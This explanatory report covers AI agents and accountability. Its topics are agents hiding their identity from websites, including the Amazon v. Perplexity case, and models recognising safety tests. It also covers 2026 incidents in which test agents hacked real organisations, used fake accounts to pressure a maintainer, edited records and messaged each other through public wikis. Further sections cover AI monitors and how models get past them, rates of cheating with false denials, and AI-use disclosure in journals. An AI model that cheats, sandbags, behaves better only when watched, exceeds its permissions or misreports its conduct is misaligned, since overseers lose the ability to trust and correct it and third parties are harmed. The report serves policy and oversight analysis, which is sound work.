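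An agent can easily avoid many refusals by lying about its name. When the same software claimed to be Chrome, 61 percent of the refusals it had met under AI names went away. Developers who want their agents to be useful therefore have a reason to give a browser's name, and each one who does so makes names less informative, which gives sites more reason to distrust them. Authors who declare that they used AI face a similar penalty if reviewers then think less of the paper, but the penalty for an honest agent is immediate and its developer can measure it.

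Sites also refuse AI fetchers that obey *robots.txt*. Of the refusals that AI fetchers met, 88 percent came from sites whose *robots.txt* didn't exclude them, while 62 percent of the sites that did exclude a fetcher served it anyway. The companies that carry the sites' traffic make many of these decisions. Cloudflare and Akamai handle 49 percent of the sites but accounted for 75 percent of the refusals.

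The person using the agent may never learn that a site treated it differently. In a separate test, AI models answered questions using the page a declared agent had received, and a second model compared their answers with answers based on the page a browser had received. When the agent had received a refusal, the answers almost always differed materially. A few sites also served agents different content. One major news publisher gave visitors with AI names a page containing a bank's sponsored text, but didn't show that text to browsers or to a visitor calling itself Googlebot.

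Chen and colleagues recommend signed requests, which would let a small developer prove an agent's identity without owning a range of IP addresses. Signing should help honest agents that sites currently mistake for impostors, but it would not help an agent that a site's owner recognises and wants to keep out.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an AI agent called the Assistant, which can shop on a customer's behalf. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not allow such agents in its store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify the Assistant and block it from the whole store.

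Amazon says it warned Perplexity at least five times from November 2024 and put up a technical barrier in August 2025, which Perplexity got around with an update released within 24 hours. *US court blocks Perplexity's AI shopping bot from Amazon* (2026) reports these allegations and the accusation that Perplexity passed Comet off as Google Chrome.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon's customer accounts while the case continued. She found that Comet entered the accounts "with the Amazon user's permission, but without authorization by Amazon".

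On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the order. Its decision depended on how the Assistant works. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* explains that the Assistant takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. The customer's browser then communicates with Amazon, and Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon directly.

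The federal law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation. The court read "whoever" to mean a person or a company, and treated the Assistant as a tool. It concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers, so Amazon was unlikely to win under either law. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary customers criminals for using an agent. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) adds that the judges found Amazon's evidence of harm weak.

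The court ruled only on access, so it didn't decide whether Perplexity had authorisation or whether hiding the Assistant's identity mattered. The ruling doesn't require agents to identify themselves or give them a right to conceal what they are. The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

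The result could be different if an agent's company controls it more closely or contacts the site from the company's own servers. ChatGPT Agent, for example, works on a virtual computer that OpenAI provides. The court also left Amazon free to restrict its customers through its terms of service and to bring other kinds of claims against Perplexity.

Wu (2026) argues in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* that disguising the Assistant shouldn't count as hacking. The customers' passwords were valid, and Amazon objected only to the software they had chosen. Wu also points out that Amazon's own agent, "Buy for Me", shops on other retailers' sites. In comments published with McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks why the law shouldn't support Amazon's clear wish to keep agents out, though he warns that websites tend to claim more control than they need.

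A duty to identify agents would let a dominant shop exclude a rival's product as easily as it excludes fraudsters, but without that duty, a site may be unable to enforce even the restrictions that the court said it could impose.

On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's request to restore the ban (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). Amazon at least knows which company's records to demand, as does a regulator investigating a company's chatbot.

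Amazon had also just begun blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from it. Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing, yet customers who sent it to the store saw a message that an unauthorised AI agent was violating Amazon's terms. Amazon therefore has some other way to recognise at least some of Muse's visits. Amazon says its earlier barrier against Comet lasted less than a day.

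Amazon's terms also let it close the accounts of customers who use agents, though Wu found nothing in the record to suggest that it had closed any over the Assistant. To close an account, Amazon would first have to identify the customer as an agent user. If the customer runs an open-source agent at home, there may be no AI company whose records Amazon could demand, and it would have to rely on its own server logs. At present, those logs are probably good evidence against an agent that doesn't try to seem human.

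## What does a safety test show when the model recognises the test?

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is probably in a safety test. A model that has it may behave better during the test than it later does with customers. This matters because several laws and most developers' own safety policies rely on test results.

### Rules that rely on test results

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how. Its safety and security chapter covers what a model can do and what it tends to do. Companies that follow the code must reduce the risk that a model deceives its testers, for example by *sandbagging* (deliberately doing badly). Their results should also be a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. A regulator could argue that a test doesn't meet this last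 requirement if the model recognises it, but the code doesn't expressly require evidence that the model didn't recognise the test.

California's SB 53 requires less. Besides publishing its safety framework, a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk when it releases a new model. The law lets the developer choose the tests and doesn't mention evaluation awareness. A developer must report when a model deceives it to get around the developer's controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit deception. The law has no similar rule for discounting good behaviour in tests. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, was amended to follow California's law closely and also doesn't require evidence about whether a model recognises tests.

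Developers' frameworks mostly set thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and call for stronger safeguards once tests show that a model has reached them. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) warned in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* that models' ability to recognise tests could undermine both the laws and these voluntary commitments. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, want developers to publish a measure of evaluation awareness next to each safety result.

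### Three ways to measure recognition

**Reading the model's reasoning.** Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and testers can count how often it mentions a possible test. This count gives only a minimum, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Montoya, Haskins and Adams showed this in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They trained a model to add type hints, which are notes in code about what kind of data a variable holds, more often in test-like settings than in ordinary ones. They then regenerated parts of its reasoning until they could detect no mention of testing. The gap between the two settings was still 7 points, and in a smaller model it was 65 points. Because the researchers had trained the models to behave this way, the experiment shows that silent recognition is possible but not how common it is.

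**Asking the model.** Li and colleagues showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked questions such as whether each transcript came from an evaluation. They chose up to five questions for each model, because questions that worked well on one model could be nearly useless on another. A model's score was the chance that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition would score 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model in each company's family scored highest, and all of these models are now several releases old.

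A model that can tell a test from real use when asked may never raise the question unprompted. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, therefore measured models' ability to make the distinction separately from their tendency to make it unprompted. Asking the model also assumes that it answers honestly, which Li and colleagues acknowledge that neither they nor earlier researchers have tested. A tester who asks the model in order to check whether a safety test is reliable is therefore relying on another self-report.

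Researchers with access to a model's internals can train a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity as it processes text. For *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau built probes from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt described a real user and the other described an AI evaluator. In all six open-weight models, the best probe scored above 0.7 on the same scale at telling test prompts from real ones. Yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers to an honesty test contained no sign that the model was aware of being tested, and the probe's readings barely predicted which answers did.

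The models may have recognised tests without saying so, or the probes may have been detecting something else. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* supports the second explanation with evidence that such probes mostly respond to the structured layout typical of benchmarks and fail on free-form prompts. But Heidari and colleagues made four of the models mention testing more often by artificially strengthening the signal inside them, so the signal has some connection to awareness. Outsiders can't run these experiments on closed models unless the developer gives them access.

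### How often current models suspect a test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 this year. In 96 percent of cases, the model considered that it might be in an *alignment evaluation*, a test of whether it behaves as intended (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

Anthropic's own figure is lower because it measures something narrower. The company used interpretability tools to examine transcripts from its automated behaviour tests, and had a judge score each from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes these figures from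 Anthropic's report on the model and objects that the company barely estimates how awareness changed the model's behaviour. The 43 percent could include transcripts in which the model resisted temptation because it thought it was being watched and others in which it took a risk because it assumed nothing was real.

OpenAI acknowledged in December that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested and may then give the answers evaluators expect (AIAIAI.FYI, *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers*, 2026). The company also watches its models during training and internal use. In tests by Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, Chinese models' awareness of being tested rose from almost nothing to near American levels within months (Chow, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, 2026). Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored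 60 percent and Claude Opus 4.5 nearly 80.

These percentages, like an AI-text detector's detection rate, mean little without a false positive rate. In one part of the study by Li and colleagues, six models classed transcripts of real coding sessions as tests about half the time. A model that flags 96 percent of tests as possible tests may also flag many conversations with ordinary customers.

### Whether suspicion changes conduct

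*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 in a *honeypot*, a task built to tempt a model into cheating. The model cheated in 34 percent of attempts, but in 7 percent when a line added to the prompt said that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line lowered the cheating rate of the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 percent.

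The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. The honeypot was an obvious trap that looked little like normal work, and peralice picked the added line because it had seemed the most telling in earlier work. Both figures also come from a test, so 34 percent isn't an estimate of cheating in real use. Fable 5.2 still cheated on a more ordinary programming task with a weakness in its grading. But Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as the next best model across a set of honeypots, so peralice had at first wondered whether Anthropic had largely solved this kind of cheating, and someone who saw only those scores would have had no reason to doubt it.

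Whether a test misleads depends on both suspicion and its effect. Suppose a model suspects a test in a share *q* of tests and a share *r* of real tasks, and that it misbehaves at a rate *s* when suspicious and *u* when not. If the tasks are otherwise alike, then

misbehaviour in real use − misbehaviour in tests = (*q* − *r*) × (*u* − *s*)

As an illustration, if we use the 96 percent for *q* and Fable 5.2's two cheating rates for *s* and *u*, and assume the model suspects a test in 10 percent of real tasks, it would misbehave in about 8 percent of tests and 31 percent of real tasks. With Fable 5.1's rates, the figures would be 53 and 57 percent. If the model were as suspicious of real tasks as of tests, the two rates would be equal, even with *q* at 96 percent. A regulator therefore needs figures for what the model does when it isn't suspicious, as well as the awareness rates that developers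 publish.

Researchers can try to estimate those numbers by suppressing the signs of awareness inside a model. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when awareness was removed and decreased when it was added. But such interventions can damage the model in other ways. Heidari and colleagues found that intervening too strongly made some models return empty or degenerate answers.

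### Is a recognised test a kind of self-report?

A safety test samples a model's ordinary conduct if the model can't recognise the test. If it can, its answers may depend on knowing that it is being tested, and the evaluator learns only how it behaves under evaluation. Similarly, a restaurant that knows when the health inspector is coming can clean its kitchen that morning, so an accurate inspection report is still poor evidence about the rest of the year. Nobody outside the model controls which behaviour appears in a test it recognises, so the result resembles a self-report more than outside detection.

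At least one evaluator has acted on this argument. Heidari and colleagues cite an Anthropic report in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model's frequent mentions of being tested made the results unreliable. More recently, Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in a replayed incident because of better training or because they were aware of the test (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026), and the good behaviour alone can't settle the question.

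A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. People know when they are sitting an exam, and many are just as honest outside it. Under Anthropic's published principles, Claude may point out that it might be in a test, but should behave as it would outside one and treat the consequences as possibly real.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026) provide the best evidence for this objection in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, a study from OpenAI. They compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in long tasks, both in tests and in comparable real use. Telling a model what the evaluation was for made a significant difference, but telling it only that it was in an evaluation did not. Stating the correct purpose moved results in the opposite direction from stating an incorrect one. All six models also did worse in tests than in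 real use, and the gaps were largest in the models that most often guessed the wrong purpose.

So recognising a test doesn't always make a model look better than it is, but the result still isn't a neutral measurement, because it depends on what the model thinks the test is about. This may help explain why Fable 5.2 reacted so strongly to a single line, since that line stated the benchmark's purpose as well as its existence. A model that correctly guesses what a safety test measures has much the same information, and better models will presumably guess correctly more often.

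### When bad behaviour still counts

A model that believes it is in a test may also behave badly because it thinks nobody can get hurt. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* reports that models sometimes comply more readily with harmful requests that seem to have no real consequences. A developer could use this finding to dismiss an embarrassing result by arguing that the model knew the victims were fictional.

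An incident in July showed why it is risky to excuse a model's bad conduct on the grounds that it thought it was being tested. During one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it (UK AISI, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, 2026). No harm resulted. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad conduct as important evidence even when the model appears to believe that everything is simulated.

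If a model misbehaves in a test it recognises, this shows that at least one belief, true or false, is enough to trigger the behaviour. Good behaviour in such a test shows much less. Similarly, when a chatbot is asked whether it is human, an admission that it is an AI is good evidence, but a denial isn't.

### Ability and conduct

An ability shown in a test is real whatever the model believed at the time, unless the model copied the answer. A model that breaks into a test server can break into a similar one elsewhere. Snorkel AI (2026) found that, during one of its programming tests, Fable 5 recognised that the task matched a change in a public software project and checked whether it had network access to look up the original solution. Snorkel AI has since tightened the restrictions on its test.

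A poor score is harder to interpret, because the model may be unable to do the task or may be holding back. Tests of ability and tests of conduct therefore have the same weak spot:

| | Worrying result | Reassuring result |
|---|---|---|
| Test of ability | The model can do it, unless it copied the answer | The model may have held back |
| Test of conduct | The behaviour is possible, even if the model thought nobody was at risk | The model may have behaved well because it recognised the test |

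Test recognition mostly weakens reassuring results, which a developer needs to release a model with lighter safeguards. The problem is easier to reduce in tests of ability than in tests of conduct. To test ability, testers can train the model further on the task, give it better tools and more time, and see whether its score rises. The EU code lists several such techniques. A model that still fails after a serious effort to make it succeed probably can't do the task. There is no equivalent for conduct, because testers who train a model to misbehave learn little about whether it would have misbehaved anyway.

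### Tests built from real use

If models recognise artificial tests, evaluators can make the tests from real work. In 2025, OpenAI researchers proposed a method that takes a real conversation, removes the last reply and has a new model write a new one. Because a real user wrote the request, it has none of the usual signs of a made-up scenario.

A replayed conversation may still contain clues that it is a test. Li and colleagues found that models rate conversations as more or less test-like depending partly on which model wrote the earlier replies, even when up to nine messages at the end were regenerated. Agents are harder to test this way because a replayed task needs simulated websites, files and tools. An inconsistency in the tool responses can reveal the test, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

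Real use also contains few of the situations that worry regulators most. If a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 conversations, an evaluator would need to replay about 300,000 for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. The evaluator could look for conversations in which a model had a chance to deceive someone or exceed its permissions. If there aren't enough of them, the evaluator has to invent some, and models have learned to recognise invented scenarios.

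The developer usually holds the conversations from real use, too. Hsu and Arnesen write that OpenAI is starting to track the gap between tests and real use directly, which would address the main doubt about recognised tests. But without access to the same conversations, an outside evaluator can't repeat the comparison and has to trust OpenAI's choice of which real situations count as comparable.

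## Can anyone check what an AI did without asking the AI or its developer?

An agent that works only inside its developer's systems leaves no evidence that an outsider can examine without the developer's help. If it reaches another organisation's website or server, that organisation has its own record. In 2026, such records revealed several incidents in which agents went beyond the limits of a test. Other incidents became known only because a company or a testing laboratory searched its own files.

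### Five kinds of evidence

Evidence about an agent's actions is more independent when the agent and its developer have less control over that evidence. The table lists the most independent kind first. A *monitor* is a system, often another AI, that reviews an agent's actions or reasoning for misconduct.

| Evidence | Who controls it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Records kept by outside systems, such as a website's server logs | The outside organisation | They may not identify the model |
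| Logs of the agent's actions | The developer or tester | Outsiders need permission or a legal order to see them |
| A monitor's verdict | Whoever sets up the monitor | The monitor can miss misconduct |
| The chain of thought | The model writes it and the developer stores it | It can leave out what matters |
| The model's own account | The model | It can be mistaken or false |

The most independent evidence can be less informative than the AI's chain of thought. A server log can show a break-in without showing why the agent attempted it, while the chain of thought may give the reason. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that, in practical settings, monitors with access to the chain of thought did better than those with access only to actions.

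A developer's logs are good evidence only while its agents can't alter them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing gained administrator access to part of its cloud systems. They could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI could still reconstruct what the agents had done.

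### What the reporting laws rely on

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay. Under the voluntary code of practice, a developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

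These deadlines all depend on what the developer knows. If nobody at the company looks through the logs, the deadline never starts to run.

The AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk systems, and companies must keep them for at least six months, but this duty doesn't cover a general-purpose model that a developer is still testing. SB 53 doesn't require developers to log their models' actions. Both laws therefore rely on developers having adequate logs, and monitors good enough to find the few entries worth reporting.

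A break-in at another company that hurts nobody may not count as an incident under SB 53, because most of the law's categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. California must provide a channel for the public to report incidents, so a company attacked by an AI agent could file a report without waiting for the developer, but only if it noticed the attack and realised that an AI was behind it.

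### What models say about their own conduct

The simplest way to find out whether a model broke the rules is to ask it. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tried this in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each task required a model to hack into a simulated network and find a hidden string of characters. The rules limited which systems it could attack and how. The researchers counted going outside those limits to get a shortcut as cheating, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone.

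An AI monitor reviewed the full record of each attempt, including the model's reasoning. The researchers revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against cheating that people had found by hand. It may still have missed some cases, so the rates are minimums.

All five models attempted to cheat, although nobody had prompted them to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

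| Model | Attempts with cheating | What its reasoning showed when it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) | AISI lacked full access |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | No sign of the cheating in 40% of cases |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | AISI lacked full access |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | No reasoning at all in 87% of cases |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | Sometimes recognised a rule and made an exception |

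More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less often, which AISI takes to mean that training methods matter as well as ability.

When the researchers asked the models about their conduct, the models didn't consistently acknowledge the cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Even when they admitted an action, they often said it was permitted. Some of these answers may reflect a misunderstanding, because the models had instructions to hack and it can be hard to distinguish allowed hacking from forbidden hacking. For the same reason, the rates may not apply to ordinary office work.

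A denial is still some evidence that a model didn't cheat. Suppose a model cheats on 12 percent of tasks, admits it half the time, and never confesses to cheating it didn't do. After a denial, the chance that it cheated falls to about 6 percent. But an investigator usually asks because something already looks wrong. If other evidence put the chance of cheating at 50 percent, a denial would lower it only to one in three.

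The chain of thought was also unreliable. Opus 4.7 chooses how much to reason before each action, and it usually wrote no reasoning before the action that broke the rules. In other cases, a model considered in its reasoning whether an action would be cheating, then took the action anyway. A monitor could catch those cases if its operator had access to the reasoning, but even a government institute lacked full access to it for two of the five models.

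### Conduct that monitors miss

Training could make a chain of thought less informative without anyone intending it. Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 40 percent of tasks, and mentions it in its reasoning in 30 percent and not in the other 10. Its developer then penalises any mention of a shortcut in the reasoning, and the model now mentions shortcuts in only 10 percent of tasks and takes them silently in 30. Someone who counted only the admissions would conclude that shortcuts had fallen by two thirds, although the model still takes them in 40 percent of tasks.

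Misconduct can also look like an honest failure. A model might do worse work on tasks it objects to without saying so. One unfinished task would be weak evidence of this, since the task may have been hard.

An outside laboratory with access to the model could look for this by giving it many pairs of equally hard tasks and describing only one task in each pair in a way the model might object to. The laboratory wouldn't need to rely on the model's explanations, though a model that detected the test could distort the result.

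AISI has been tracking how easily monitors can still catch misconduct. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines *monitorability* as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In May, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues concluded in *Loss of Oversight*, from interviews with 25 experts, that the foundations of current oversight were likely to erode unless developers acted. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues followed with *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), which includes measurements from AISI's tests of unreleased models. They report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

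A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main figures:

- **Work without written reasoning.** GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any steps. The best of the earlier models managed problems of about six minutes.
- **Control over written reasoning.** Recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when someone instructs them to. They still find this hard to keep up over tens of thousands of words, and the report has no figures on how often it happens in ordinary use.
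- **Monitors that see only actions.** In the most weakly protected of several simulated test environments, 45 percent of the escapes that Claude Mythos 5.2 attempted succeeded without an alert. For earlier models the figure was below 15 percent.

The 45 percent figure comes from AISI's test of a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, and it excludes the 64 percent of runs in which the model refused. If all the remaining runs count as attempts, the model escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. The mathematics result may matter more in the long run, because a monitor can't read steps that a model never writes down. That result doesn't show that models leave steps out in order to hide anything.

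### Who noticed the 2026 incidents

The best way to judge whether outsiders can detect what an AI did is to check whether they have done so. This table covers six publicly known cases from 2026 in which agents went beyond the limits of a test.

| Case | Who noticed first | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI models | Hugging Face, though OpenAI had seen earlier warning signs | Hugging Face's own records |
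| Claude models broke into three organisations | Anthropic | Records of its tests |
| An OpenAI model broke into a real website during tests by Irregular, a security company | Irregular, after Anthropic had alerted it to a related problem | Irregular's logs |
| Agents targeted real people during an AISI test | AISI | Unusual traffic leaving its systems |
| OpenAI agents exchanged messages on a public wiki | Outside researchers | The messages |
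| Agents apparently built by OpenAI acted on more websites | Outside researchers | Traces on those sites |

Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and could tell that an AI agent system was responsible, but not which model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 19 July, OpenAI's security tool raised an alert about OpenAI's internal systems. A day later, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced after the break-in. Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server, so the victim's records held a clue to who was responsible.

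OpenAI's technical report shows that the company had earlier chances to act. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to similar activity, and they decided the test could continue. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken over a server that supplied software to the tests. They took the server offline, but testing resumed two days later, and the agents later broke into Hugging Face. The public heard about the misconduct only after that attack.

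OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with Irregular. The earliest incidents dated from April. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

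One outside system caught part of this. A Claude model published a malicious package in PyPI, the public library of Python software, and PyPI's automatic checks removed it after about an hour, by which time 15 real systems had run it. The checks could detect malicious software whether or not an AI had written it, but connecting the package with Claude required Anthropic's records.

AISI, an outside tester, had its own incident, which came to light on 28 July. Its *Incident Report* says that general security monitoring flagged the traffic, not a monitor built to watch the test. Agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. A software maintainer had refused the malicious code described earlier, and the agent responsible edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Outside records can therefore mislead too if the agent can edit them. AISI had deliberately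 given the agents internet access, so it stresses that none of them escaped the test environment.

OpenAI learned about its own models' part in these tests from the testers. Irregular told it on 29 July and AISI did so on 3 August (OpenAI, 2026). When someone else runs the test, the developer may not have the logs either.

In September, four outside researchers found OpenAI agents using public wikis to work together on a web research test. Willison (2026) writes in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that the agents had exchanged thousands of messages over weeks. OpenAI didn't say when it had learned of the activity. It called the incident similar to ones it had already disclosed and argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing unintended behaviour (Fortune, 2026). Days later, Fortune (2026) reported that researchers had identified more affected sites.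 Meta has said that its models hacked real systems during testing, but Axios doesn't report who noticed first.

Outsiders found the incidents that left traces in public or in a victim's well-kept records. The developer or tester had to find the quieter ones, and nobody noticed the earliest of these at Anthropic for three months. The table omits incidents that nobody has found, so it probably makes outside detection look better than it is.

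Developers' records were important even when an outsider noticed an incident first. Hugging Face could describe the attack, but OpenAI's logs were needed to establish that the agents had been trying to solve a test. Developers' first accounts can also be incomplete. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that both companies later said their incidents had gone further than they had first reported.

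### Does review by people still work?

The companies did disclose these incidents, often in embarrassing detail, and people who looked through the records found misconduct. Anthropic identified all three of its incidents within a day of starting its review. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of earlier cases, includes 25 in which agents both exceeded their instructions and concealed something. No agent in the catalogue effectively disabled a monitor or erased the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. Taylor, speaking only for himself, calls present oversight "pretty decent".

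This is good evidence that logs are still worth reading. OpenAI failed to act on warnings in May and June, and better detection alone wouldn't have fixed that. But we can't tell from a catalogue of known incidents how many agents avoided detection, and routine monitoring covers only the activity someone applies it to.

People also can't read every record. A reviewer who read 30 of GPT-5.4's 475 attempts in the cheating study would almost certainly find at least one case of cheating. But at Anthropic, the serious incidents occurred in six of 141,006 runs, so a reviewer who read 1,000 runs at random would have about a 4 percent chance of seeing any of them. Finding rare incidents requires software that searches all the records, and people then have to check what it flags.

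Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says manual review is still necessary but not enough. The incidents it describes occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Ordinary security software didn't help much, because in a hacking test it flags most of what the agent is supposed to do. AISI has since added monitoring that can flag or block actions during a test, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

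Independent reviewers can make a developer's account more credible. OpenAI worked with the research groups METR and Redwood Research to assess its agents' behaviour, and Anthropic has discussed giving METR access to all its transcripts. These reviewers have much better evidence than the public, but only because the developers invited them. Authorities can demand evidence without an invitation. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, and other states asked the company to preserve internal documents.

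### The European Commission's inquiries

OpenAI and Anthropic both volunteered documents, but the European Commission's AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin (2026) in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. Its requests to leading developers cover security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

As of 6 December, the Commission hadn't opened a formal investigation of either company. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that a spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing their replies. Formal proceedings could begin in December or January and could lead to fines of up to 3 percent of yearly sales.

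The replies are self-reports, but the AI Act lets the Commission fine a company for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The Commission could also compare OpenAI's reply with Hugging Face's records. That would be harder for the Anthropic incidents, since the two organisations Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything.

The AI Act may not cover these incidents. It exempts research, and some lawyers argue that this exemption includes testing before release. People familiar with the inquiries told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the Commission would have to rely on whatever companies choose to disclose about agents that escape during a test.

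## How often do researchers declare their use of AI when journals require it?

Thousands of academic journals require authors to declare their use of AI, and anyone can count the declarations in published papers. Academic publishing therefore offers the most direct evidence of how people behave when a rule about AI relies on self-report. The share of papers with a declaration ranges from 0.1 percent to nearly all, depending on the field, the year and how authors must declare AI use.

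He and Bu (2025) made the largest count, in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*. They checked the rules of 5,114 leading journals in January 2025 and found that about 70 percent had a policy on authors' use of AI. Nearly all of these policies allowed AI if authors disclosed it. Only 27 journals banned it, and two allowed it without requiring disclosure.

He and Bu then estimated the share of AI writing in the abstracts of 5.2 million papers from January 2021 to June 2025. They mainly did this by counting the adjectives in a large group of abstracts and finding the mixture of human and AI text that best explained the counts. The estimated share rose sharply from 2023, and its growth didn't differ significantly between journals with and without a policy.

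Authors could usually use AI without breaking the policies if they disclosed it, since 97 percent of the journals that require disclosure allow AI help with writing and editing. But among 75,172 full papers published since 2023, He and Bu found only 76 that disclosed AI help with writing. About two thirds of the 76 appeared in journals with a policy, which is close to the share of journals that have one, so the policies don't seem to have increased disclosure much either.

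### One declaration for every 40 papers

Disclosure rose from 0.01 percent of papers in early 2023 to 0.43 percent in the first quarter of 2025. He and Bu estimate that, in that quarter, papers with signs of AI writing outnumbered papers that disclosed AI use by about 40 to 1, which implies that roughly 17 percent of all papers showed such signs.

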